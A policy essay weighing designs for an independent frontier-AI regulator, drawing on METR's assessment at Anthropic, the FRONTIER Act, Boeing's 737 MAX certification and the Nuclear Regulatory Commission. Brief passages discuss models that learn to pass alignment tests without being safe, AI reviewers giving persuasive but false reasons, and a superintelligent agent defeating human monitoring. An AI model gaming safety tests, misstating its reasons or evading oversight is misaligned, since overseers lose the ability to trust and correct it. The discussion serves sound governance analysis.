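Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test advanced models but can't require companies to provide them. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers control its budget and can reorganise it without an act of Parliament. It tests models by agreement with the companies and can't stop a release, but it still gets early access to models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported on its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

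Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reported in June 2026 that an executive order had sought to establish the center but that it had no funding without Congress. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given CAISI $300 million for three years of testing. The draft would also have written the center into law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

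Obernolte has a separate bill for that purpose, which the House Science Committee approved on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce, acting through an under secretary, to set up the center within 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not make the center's findings more independent, because the people who run it would still work for the Secretary.

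Giving a regulator more power would not immediately solve the technical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. The FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty, since it gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

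### Evaluators whom the companies let in

Private organisations also test frontier models, on terms the developers agree to. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations said that developers granted access at their discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Two developers offered more access that autumn.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, would have access much like its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

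In its first results, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. But METR also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic couldn't prevent that.

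OpenAI followed in mid-November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if it held back a warning until after a model went on sale.

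Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the examiner. The evaluators answer to their own organisations, and a company that disliked their work could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

The FRONTIER Act would change who sees the unedited version. A verifier would have to send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first. A company could still redact the reports it publishes on its models, but it would have to justify each redaction and give the Under Secretary the full text. (The bill is less clear about the yearly audits. One clause sends the Under Secretary a redacted copy, while another seems to require a complete one.)

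### What US law still allows

| Design | Powers | Insulation | Funding | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Rules, reports, fines and emergency orders; perhaps licences | Five members, but probably no enforceable protection from dismissal | Undecided; perhaps AI companies | The president, Congress and courts |
| Commerce office (FRONTIER Act) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed verifiers; the Secretary can suspend a model | Almost none | Unclear beyond registration fees; companies hire the verifiers | The Secretary, the president, Congress and courts |
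| FINRA-style body | Tests before release, voluntary at first and compulsory later | A private board; who would appoint it is undecided | AI companies, in Hassabis's version | The SEC |
| UK institute and CAISI | None; they test by agreement | None in law | The government's budget | Ministers in Britain, the Secretary in the US, and legislators |
| Private evaluators | None; they test by agreement | Free of politicians, but dependent on companies for access | Varies; METR relies mainly on donations | Their own boards |

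Congress could create any of these bodies, but not always with the independence their supporters want. *Slaughter* almost certainly rules out for-cause removal protection for Sunstein's commission, unless Congress limits it to investigating AI companies and reporting its findings. It isn't clear how far such a commission could force a company to open its models.

Funding a regulator from outside the yearly budget also remains lawful, since the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. Having AI companies fund a commission would protect it from Congress's budget committees, but not from the president. If the president can dismiss commissioners at will, such funding could even make the commission more obedient to the president, because Congress would have lost its main means of countering the president's influence.

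The Commerce office raises the fewest constitutional problems because it has so little independence. Congress might be able to give it more by protecting the Under Secretary from dismissal. An Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary would probably be an "inferior officer", and *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect such officers. But in a 2020 case about the consumer finance bureau, the Court described the exception for inferior officers as covering those with limited duties and no role in making policy. The Under Secretary would write binding rules, and so is unlikely to qualify.

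A FINRA-style body would have to stay private to shield its board from the president, and that limits what it can do. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body would presumably also have to wait for the SEC before keeping a model off the market, and the president can replace the SEC's commissioners. If the government appointed the board instead, courts might treat the body as part of the government. The Supreme Court did this in 2010 with the SEC-appointed board that oversees auditors, and it struck down part of the board members' protection from dismissal.

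Congress can also give some enforcement power to people whom no president can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, receive incident reports and sue companies for penalties. Other federal laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, already let them sue. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the FRONTIER Act would pause the state's case until the federal one ended. A president who wanted to be lenient with a company could therefore have the Justice Department bring a weak case and pursue it slowly.

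## Whether an independent AI agency would know enough and resist pressure

Most of the American plans would create a regulator that the president controls. How much that matters depends on whether an AI regulator is needed because politicians don't understand the models, or because they understand them well enough but can't be trusted to stop a popular one.

### The argument from knowledge

The first argument has three premises:

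1. AI changes faster than legislators can amend statutes.
2. Legislators and their staff can't judge the technical evidence themselves.
3. An agency could hire people who can, and keep learning as AI changes.

Its supporters conclude that legislators should hand technical decisions about frontier AI to an independent agency.

The speed of AI progress is a reason to delegate the technical details of regulation, but not by itself a reason to insulate whoever handles them from political pressure. METR estimates that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it used to make in two. If that pace continued, a law that took eighteen months to pass would apply to models more advanced than its drafters had in mind, by what used to be almost three years of progress. Legislators can avoid rewriting the law for every new model if it sets a goal and lets someone else update the tests.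 Keeping chatbots from helping to make a pathogen, for example, will probably remain a goal for longer than any particular test for it. But a minister could update the tests as well as an agency could.

Legislators could also hire experts. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995. Legislators can also demand documents, as a House of Commons committee recently tried to do when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have little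 power to punish a refusal. Congress can issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges it to send one to Anthropic.

Asking ministers may not help much either. In Reed and Elmore's exchange *USA* (2026), a Conservative MP asked whether the Foreign Secretary had spoken to the US about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. The minister's answer covered the G7, the G20 and the British institute's tests, but not the pause.

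A committee with the full document would still have to interpret it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it. A committee that also covers business and trade is unlikely to do better without a permanent technical staff, and a legislature that hired such a staff would already have built much of an agency.

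### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most serious objection to the knowledge argument is that the best people and information are inside the companies, so an agency would always know less than they do. But METR's assessment shows that a few outsiders can learn a lot.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

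Greater access allowed METR to go from criticizing Anthropic's reasoning in May to making its own estimate by November. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report with less access and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

It could also compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2, so its readers could hardly have known how close the judgement was. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*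 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz had already inferred a large speed-up from public statements and was surprised that METR's staff hadn't expected one. He may have been right, but a regulator that recalled a model based on a blogger's extrapolation would have trouble defending the decision in court.

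Anthropic limited METR's access. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, and received an offer but declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

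A regulator with legal powers could insist on the computing check, keep its access after an argument, and demand data from several companies at once. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Internal data from the rivals would help show which explanation is right.

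Legal powers wouldn't stop companies from offering the regulator's staff better jobs, and few people are suited to the work. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the UK's institute, so governments are partly borrowing from the same small group. Still, two and a half people learned a lot in eleven weeks, which suggests that an agency would need a modest number of very good evaluators rather than a staff as large as the companies'.

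The objection also assumes that the companies know the answers. Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers most company claims about this risk too vague to verify and thinks outsiders should be producing new evidence. An agency that began today would know less than the companies about how their models work, but the gap would be much smaller on whether those models are safe.

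### Independent, or just well staffed?

Nothing described so far requires an agency to be independent. The UK AI Security Institute works under ministers and still tests leading models before their release. If Parliament gave it the power to demand access, it could do most of what METR did at Anthropic and some things METR couldn't.

Independence starts to matter when a finding is unwelcome. Anthropic could defend both versions of its August report, but the public version was more reassuring. A ministry that had promised voters an AI boom would have a similar reason to choose the more reassuring wording.

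Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator is too friendly to a company. If a regulator saw everything but published only its verdicts, the public would have to trust the regulator instead of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details are kept secret because they could help malicious actors or competitors. A public agency would face the same problem, but it could at least decide for itself what was too dangerous to publish.

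The knowledge argument therefore supports protecting the people who investigate and publish much more than it supports insulating whoever decides on a release. This narrower protection also has a better chance in American courts, since *Slaughter* left room for independent bodies that only investigate and report.

### The argument from commitment

The second argument would apply even if ministers were excellent computer scientists:

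1. The public is better off if companies expect the government to stop unsafe models.
2. Once an unsafe model is ready, the government will be tempted to allow it.
3. Companies will foresee this and take less care.
4. An agency would hold firm where a minister would give way.

Suppose a company is about to finish a powerful model and can spend a year making it safe. Releasing it without that work would give the public growth and military advantage worth 10, but also a 10% chance of an accident that causes harm of 80. The expected harm is 8, so the net benefit is 2. The safety work would remove the danger, but the public would lose 2 and the company 4 from the delay.

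| What happens | Public | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The company does the safety work and releases the model | 8 | 6 |
| The company skips the work and the government allows release | 2 | 10 |
| The company skips the work and the government blocks the model | 0 | 0 |

The government should promise in advance to block an unsafe model. If the company believes the promise, it expects to get 6 if it does the safety work and 0 if it skips it, so it does the work. The public then gets 8, and the government never has to block anything. But if the company skips the work anyway, the public gets 2 if the government allows the release and 0 if the government blocks it, so even a government that cares only about the public will allow it. The company expects this and skips the work to get 10 instead of 6, which leaves the public with 2.

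This temptation exists only when the expected harm is between 2 and 10. If the harm were above 10, blocking would still be the best choice when the time came to decide, and an honest government wouldn't need an agency to make it act. If the harm were below 2, the delay wouldn't be worth it. The commitment argument is therefore weakest for a model that everyone agrees would be catastrophic, the case its supporters usually have in mind, and stronger for a model that would probably be fine.

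Governments sometimes resist pressure. In June 2026 the US restricted Anthropic's best models, which the company thought excessive. But officials decided that case as it arose, and the same discretion would let them be lenient next time.

Companies may also take care without any threat. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a law would bind Anthropic's rivals, so the company presumably doubts that voluntary restraint will last.

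The promise to block is a mistake if nobody knows how to do the safety work. Suppose the work succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the model as dangerous as before. If the regulator always blocks unsafe models, the company expects to earn 10q from trying and must pay 4, so it tries only if q is above 0.4. Below that, it abandons the model and the public gets 0 instead of 2. For loss of control, q may be low because anyone can measure so little about the risk. It is probably higher for a leaky security system or a model that answers questions about pathogens, where engineers at least know what they are trying to fix.

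### If the president can fire the regulator

An agency whose leaders serve at the president's pleasure might hold firm only some of the time, with probability h. The safety work gains the company a sale only if the work succeeds and the agency would otherwise have blocked the model, so its expected gain is 10qh, and the company does the work if qh is above 0.4. With q at 0.8, an agency that sometimes gives way can still be useful if it holds firm more than half the time, but otherwise it is no better than the minister.

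Without legal protection, h stays high only if overruling the agency would do the president enough political damage. In the example, the president gains 2 by allowing the release, so firing the regulator is worthwhile only if the damage is below 2. The damage was large for Nixon in 1973 and apparently small for Trump in 2025. It would be larger if the agency had to publish its finding before anyone could reverse it, because the president would then have to fire someone who had just publicly warned the country. A new agency would not yet have a reputation to protect it, and the US Food and Drug Administration took decades to build the one that made overruling it so awkward.

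What happens if nobody acts may matter even more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a president who wants a model released only needs the Secretary of Commerce to do nothing. If models needed a licence, as medicines do, the model would stay off the market until a replacement regulator personally signed the approval.

Congress can require licences without protecting anyone from dismissal. Licensing would partly substitute for that protection, but it would have serious drawbacks if the regulator were slow.

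### Promoter, customer and regulator

The example assumes that ministers care only about the public. Suppose they also count a private gain of 5, such as votes from an economic boom that comes before any accident. They would then allow a model with an expected harm of 12, although the public would be worse off by 2. An agency without that private gain would refuse, even if it had made no earlier promise.

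Governments do have such interests. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. The government therefore stood to earn money from sales it restricts on security grounds.

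The conflict can also make a government too harsh. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Four months later his administration restricted foreigners' access to the company's best models. The two decisions may be unrelated, but a government that has just quarrelled with a supplier will struggle to convince people that it is regulating the supplier impartially.

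In Britain, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A more personal conflict arose in 2026, when officials learned on 31 July that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to take a job at Anthropic. ARIA is a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. Officials decided he could keep both roles if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), two days after the appointment became public, the chair of the Commons science committee called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest.

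Clifford resigned two days later. McDonald (2026), the science minister, said Clifford would stay until 6 November on stricter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. ARIA isn't a regulator, so no safety decision was at stake. But officials had thought the conflict manageable, and their view wasn't tested against anyone else's until the conflict received publicity.

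Separating the agency that promotes AI from the one that regulates it would help. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs for nuclear power, and Congress split it in 1974 largely for that reason. Congress could separate the two jobs for AI without protecting the regulator's leaders from dismissal, by placing the regulator outside the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. But the president would still be in charge of the agencies that promote, buy and regulate AI unless the regulator's leaders had that protection.

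### When the regulator's experts are machines

An agency may not have enough people to review everything an AI company's systems do, so it may use AI to help, as evaluators already do. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of AI, mostly to analyse data. METR probably used Anthropic's own models, in which case it relied partly on the company's product to assess the company.

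An AI reviewer may share the faults of the model it reviews. Regulators could reduce this risk by using models from different companies and by testing the reviewer. For example, they could hide 50 records of known misconduct among ordinary ones. If the reviewer found all 50, regulators could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of such cases. This test works only for kinds of misconduct that people already know how to plant.

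Caputo suggests treating an AI system much as American law treats an agency. Humans should delegate to it only for specific, limited purposes and under clear guidance, and they might keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, largely for themselves. The system should give reasons for its decisions, and consider and answer public comments. For instance, an AI might research a safety threshold and propose a number, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. A company might let an AI assign the staff who look for flaws in its models, but require human approval for very large changes.

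These rules are sensible, but two of them could easily become formalities. Courts require an agency to give its true reasons, but an AI system can produce a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually give people more insight into an AI's reasons than they have into an official's. Human approval can also become automatic. An official given a thousand-page AI analysis would face much the same pressure to sign as the European Commission does when it has a day to endorse a bank rescue.

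*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a deeper objection about a future superintelligent system with governing authority, not today's tools. Delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the power back. If the agent is far more intelligent than the principal, it understands the principal much better than the principal understands it, and monitoring fails. Courts, auditors and legislators fail as safeguards too, because they rely on the same human ability to follow what the agent is doing.

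Parliament already relies on toxicologists whose work few MPs could check, so a gap in knowledge doesn't by itself rule out relying on experts. But other toxicologists can check that work, and MPs can eventually see whether the bees survived. Some AI evaluations can also be checked. If an AI reviewer reports a way to break into a system, an engineer can try it. A report that a model has no hidden aims is much harder to check, and a good track record would mean little if the reviewer's mistakes only came to light in a disaster.

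Readily available AI expertise would also weaken the argument that an agency is needed for its knowledge. If an AI system could assess a new model as well as the agency's staff, a minister or parliamentary committee could consult it directly. They would still need someone they trusted to check the system, and the minister would still be tempted to ignore its findings.

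## Whether an independent AI agency would be captured, over-cautious or unaccountable

An AI agency could hire excellent evaluators, stand up to ministers and still do its job badly. It might come to share the regulated companies' view of safety, or it might reject too many products because nobody blames a regulator for products that never existed. Critics accuse the US Federal Aviation Administration of growing too close to Boeing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of stifling the nuclear industry. Even if an AI agency avoided both problems, it might be making choices that belong to voters.

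### Boeing certifies Boeing

For more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let engineers employed by manufacturers check on its behalf whether designs meet the rules. They are supposed to handle routine matters so that government engineers can concentrate on new or dangerous ones. Other countries do something similar, and for a long time the results looked excellent. In 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per passenger had fallen by 95% in 20 years.

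In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor, although the plane carried two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

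During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the plane's stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the company did not submit certification documents on these changes. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

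Some of the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA knew more about MCAS than the agency did. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took over ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016, one of the engineers acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the agency and was not required to.

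In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of these engineers said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and blamed the crashes partly on regulatory capture.

The FAA was captured without being very independent of politicians. It is part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate certification work to manufacturers. About three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, President Trump signed a law encouraging this delegation, which Boeing had lobbied for. But political control may also have helped to get the plane grounded. On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the MAX. The president announced the grounding the next day, though the FAA attributed the decision to new evidence.

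That November the FAA took back the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, as AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* and Leeham News' *FAA assumes MAX inspections, won’t slow deliveries, agency says* (2019) describe. Inspecting each finished plane can catch a loose bolt but not a dangerous design. Since December 2020 a bipartisan law has gone further, requiring the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it and to examine new safety-critical features before delegating work on them. The FAA can also fine managers who interfere with those engineers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021) credits the law partly to the committee's own inquiry.

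The reform has been slow to take hold. In February 2024 an expert group reported that these engineers could still face retaliation at Boeing. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a MAX in mid-flight. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again.

### Would AI evaluators do the same?

Boeing certified the MAX as the twelfth variant of a plane from 1967, which focused attention on individual changes and away from how they worked together. AI companies change their models far more often. An evaluator might approve one version and never see the update that made it dangerous. The law would therefore have to define which changes require a new assessment, because a company that decides this for itself has the same incentive as Boeing to call a change minor. (The rule on how far a new version of a plane can rely on an old approval is one of two points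 on which the Department of Transportation OIG still lists its recommendations as open.)

Industry funding would not necessarily give AI developers the kind of influence Boeing had over the FAA. Boeing gained that influence even though taxes on airline tickets and the general budget pay for most of the FAA's work. Funding threatens a regulator's independence when it depends on the regulator's decisions. A levy on all large AI developers, at a rate fixed by law, would give an agency no financial reason to approve a particular model. A verifier hired by the company, as under the FRONTIER Act, could lose a client if its findings were unfavorable. However, the bill would close one of the gaps in the Boeing case by preventing the company from withholding the verifier's findings from the government.

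An agency would find it harder to avoid sharing staff with AI companies. METR's evaluators don't work for Anthropic, which makes them more independent than Boeing's engineers were, but one of them was discussing a job there during the assessment. An agency could bar its staff from joining AI companies for two years after they leave, but this would make recruiting harder. It would probably have to pay far above normal government salaries. People on government salaries can also be too lenient, as the research on bank lobbying suggests.

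### Reactors that nobody built

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a reputation for being over-cautious. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the public and Congress blamed it for doing too little. Nobody held it responsible for the pollution from coal plants that ran because a utility had given up on a reactor. Its critics argue that officials who are blamed only for being too lenient will be too strict. No company took a power reactor from first application to operation under the commission's rules between its opening in 1975 and 2023, when Vogtle 3 in Georgia began operating.

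Cost and demand explain much of this record. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the industry was in trouble before Three Mile Island. The commission licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and utilities have finished two. Those two cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of another pair, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas made the rest unattractive.

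The commission's rules also affect those costs, so regulation may have done harm even when the commission granted a licence. After Three Mile Island, new requirements forced builders to redo work on half-finished plants. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Builders in France, under a different regulator, finished the Flamanville reactor 12 years late at about four times its planned cost. The commission probably made reactors slower to build and more expensive, but a more relaxed one would not have produced the hundreds of plants that its harshest critics imagine.

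Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the House by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. The act cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and ordered the commission to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. The commission adopted a new statement in January 2025.

President Trump went much further. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review. In May he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk. He dismissed Commissioner Hanson in June. In December the staff finished reviewing TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the 27 they had planned.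 It will take decades to find out whether the faster reviews are as good as the slower ones.

If an AI agency were over-cautious, legislators could correct it in public without giving the president control of individual decisions, as the ADVANCE Act shows. If the president could dismiss commissioners who refused a licence, the agency might start to fear blame for refusing licences instead of for granting them.

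An AI agency would also face pressure from users that the nuclear commission mostly escaped. Millions of people already use the previous version of a chatbot, and its maker can tell them what they are missing, whereas an unbuilt reactor has no customers to complain. Over-caution is more likely when the people who lose out don't know it, such as patients waiting for a drug that an AI system would have helped to find. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Requiring the agency to publish an estimate of what people lose from each delay would make such losses easier to see.

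### Applying Tucker's tests

Whether an AI agency would pass Tucker's tests for insulation depends on how much of AI it covers.

Tucker requires wide agreement on a clear goal, and Americans do agree on some aims. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both aims and on promoting innovation, which can conflict with the other two. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. An agency responsible for all five aims could justify almost anything. An agency that only had to stop AI from helping to cause mass deaths would have a much clearer goal.

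Even then, people disagree about how much to sacrifice for it. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked it as "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation".

The agency's success would also be hard to measure. Disasters are too rare to judge it by, and researchers don't agree on which tests to use instead. METR found rapid acceleration at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced in their evaluation. Both findings can be true, but an agency monitoring for AI that improves itself could appear attentive or inattentive depending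 on which kind of test it chose.

Regulating AI also creates winners and losers. Delaying a model costs its maker revenue and helps its rivals, and blocking biology questions makes everyone slightly safer but greatly frustrates biologists. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review that the Securities and Exchange Commission is "rightly not fully insulated" because it has to trade off competing values. An agency that regulated AI's effects on jobs, elections and children would constantly have to make such trade-offs. A laboratory that measured how much a model helps someone build a weapon would make far fewer of them, and would come close to passing all of Tucker's tests.

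### How much risk is acceptable?

The difference between measuring a risk and accepting it is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research and save 8 lives a year. It would also make an attack with an engineered virus, which would kill 10,000 people, slightly more likely. Safeguards would cut the added risk to a quarter, but they would also block some legitimate research, so the model would save only 6 lives. The experts are unsure how large the added risk is:

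| Estimate | Added yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Central | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 1.25 |
| High | 1 in 500 | 20 | 5 |

On the low estimate, the safeguards reduce the net number of lives the model saves from 7 to 5.75. On the central estimate, they raise it from 3 to 4.75. On the high estimate, they turn a net loss of 12 lives into a net gain of 1.

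Suppose the law forbids any release that adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year. The company can release the model without safeguards if the agency must use the central estimate, but has to add them if the agency must use the high one. The scientists could agree on every number in the table and still not know which estimate to use, because that depends on how much a society is willing to give up to avoid being wrong. The society might also decide that 10,000 deaths at once are worse than 10,000 separate ones. If it counted each death in an attack twice, the central estimate of 5 deaths would become 10, and the model without safeguards would no longer be worth its risk.

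A legislature could settle these questions by writing the limit and the choice of estimate into law. The agency would then produce the estimates and apply the limit, which would still involve some judgment. Evaluators have to decide how skilled an attacker to assume and how hard to try to get past the safeguards, and a more pessimistic choice could put a model over the limit. If the agency published these assumptions, others could see how changing them affects the result.

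Regulators have often decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident. That limit may be sensible, but five appointed commissioners chose it without a vote in Congress.

### Legislatures and citizens' assemblies

Congress may not be ready to vote on such a limit for AI. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls Congress unprepared and recommends a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, like those that rethought the role of US intelligence agencies after the Cold War and investigated the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could put two or three limits before Congress and explain the drawbacks of each, so that legislators could choose between them without having to understand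 virology.

Nixon (2026), in *The Unaccountability Trap in Government*, argues that handing hard choices to independent bodies makes politicians worse, because voters who believe that somebody else controls the things that matter feel free to elect entertainers. In her view, expertise should inform the judgment of elected representatives, not replace it. The theory is plausible, but she offers no test of it. She also concedes that presidents have always controlled defence and the Justice Department, and that power has not obviously made voters choose more carefully.

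Leaving the matter to legislators doesn't guarantee that they will decide. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) complain that the US government keeps stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology. The use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 looks like an example. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rewrite the old rules and create an expert agency. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any new law.

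A citizens' assembly could choose the limit instead. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes how France tried this for climate policy in 2019. The organisers drew 150 people by lot to reflect the population's age, sex, education and geography, and paid them for their time. Over seven sessions, the members heard from experts, debated, and produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels while respecting social justice. President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without a filter", but the resulting 2021 law weakened several of the most important ones.

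Some participants felt that experts were steering them, and activists lobbied them outside the building. These would be serious problems for an AI assembly too, since many of the experts it needed would have worked for AI companies. Still, ordinary people could debate the choice in the table above after a few days' preparation. They could not meet for months before every release, so an assembly is better suited to setting a general limit than to applying it.

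A citizens' assembly has its own accountability problem, because nobody can question its members or vote them out after it ends. Ireland dealt with this by holding a referendum in 2018 after an assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law. About two-thirds of voters supported the change.

### Liability and resilience

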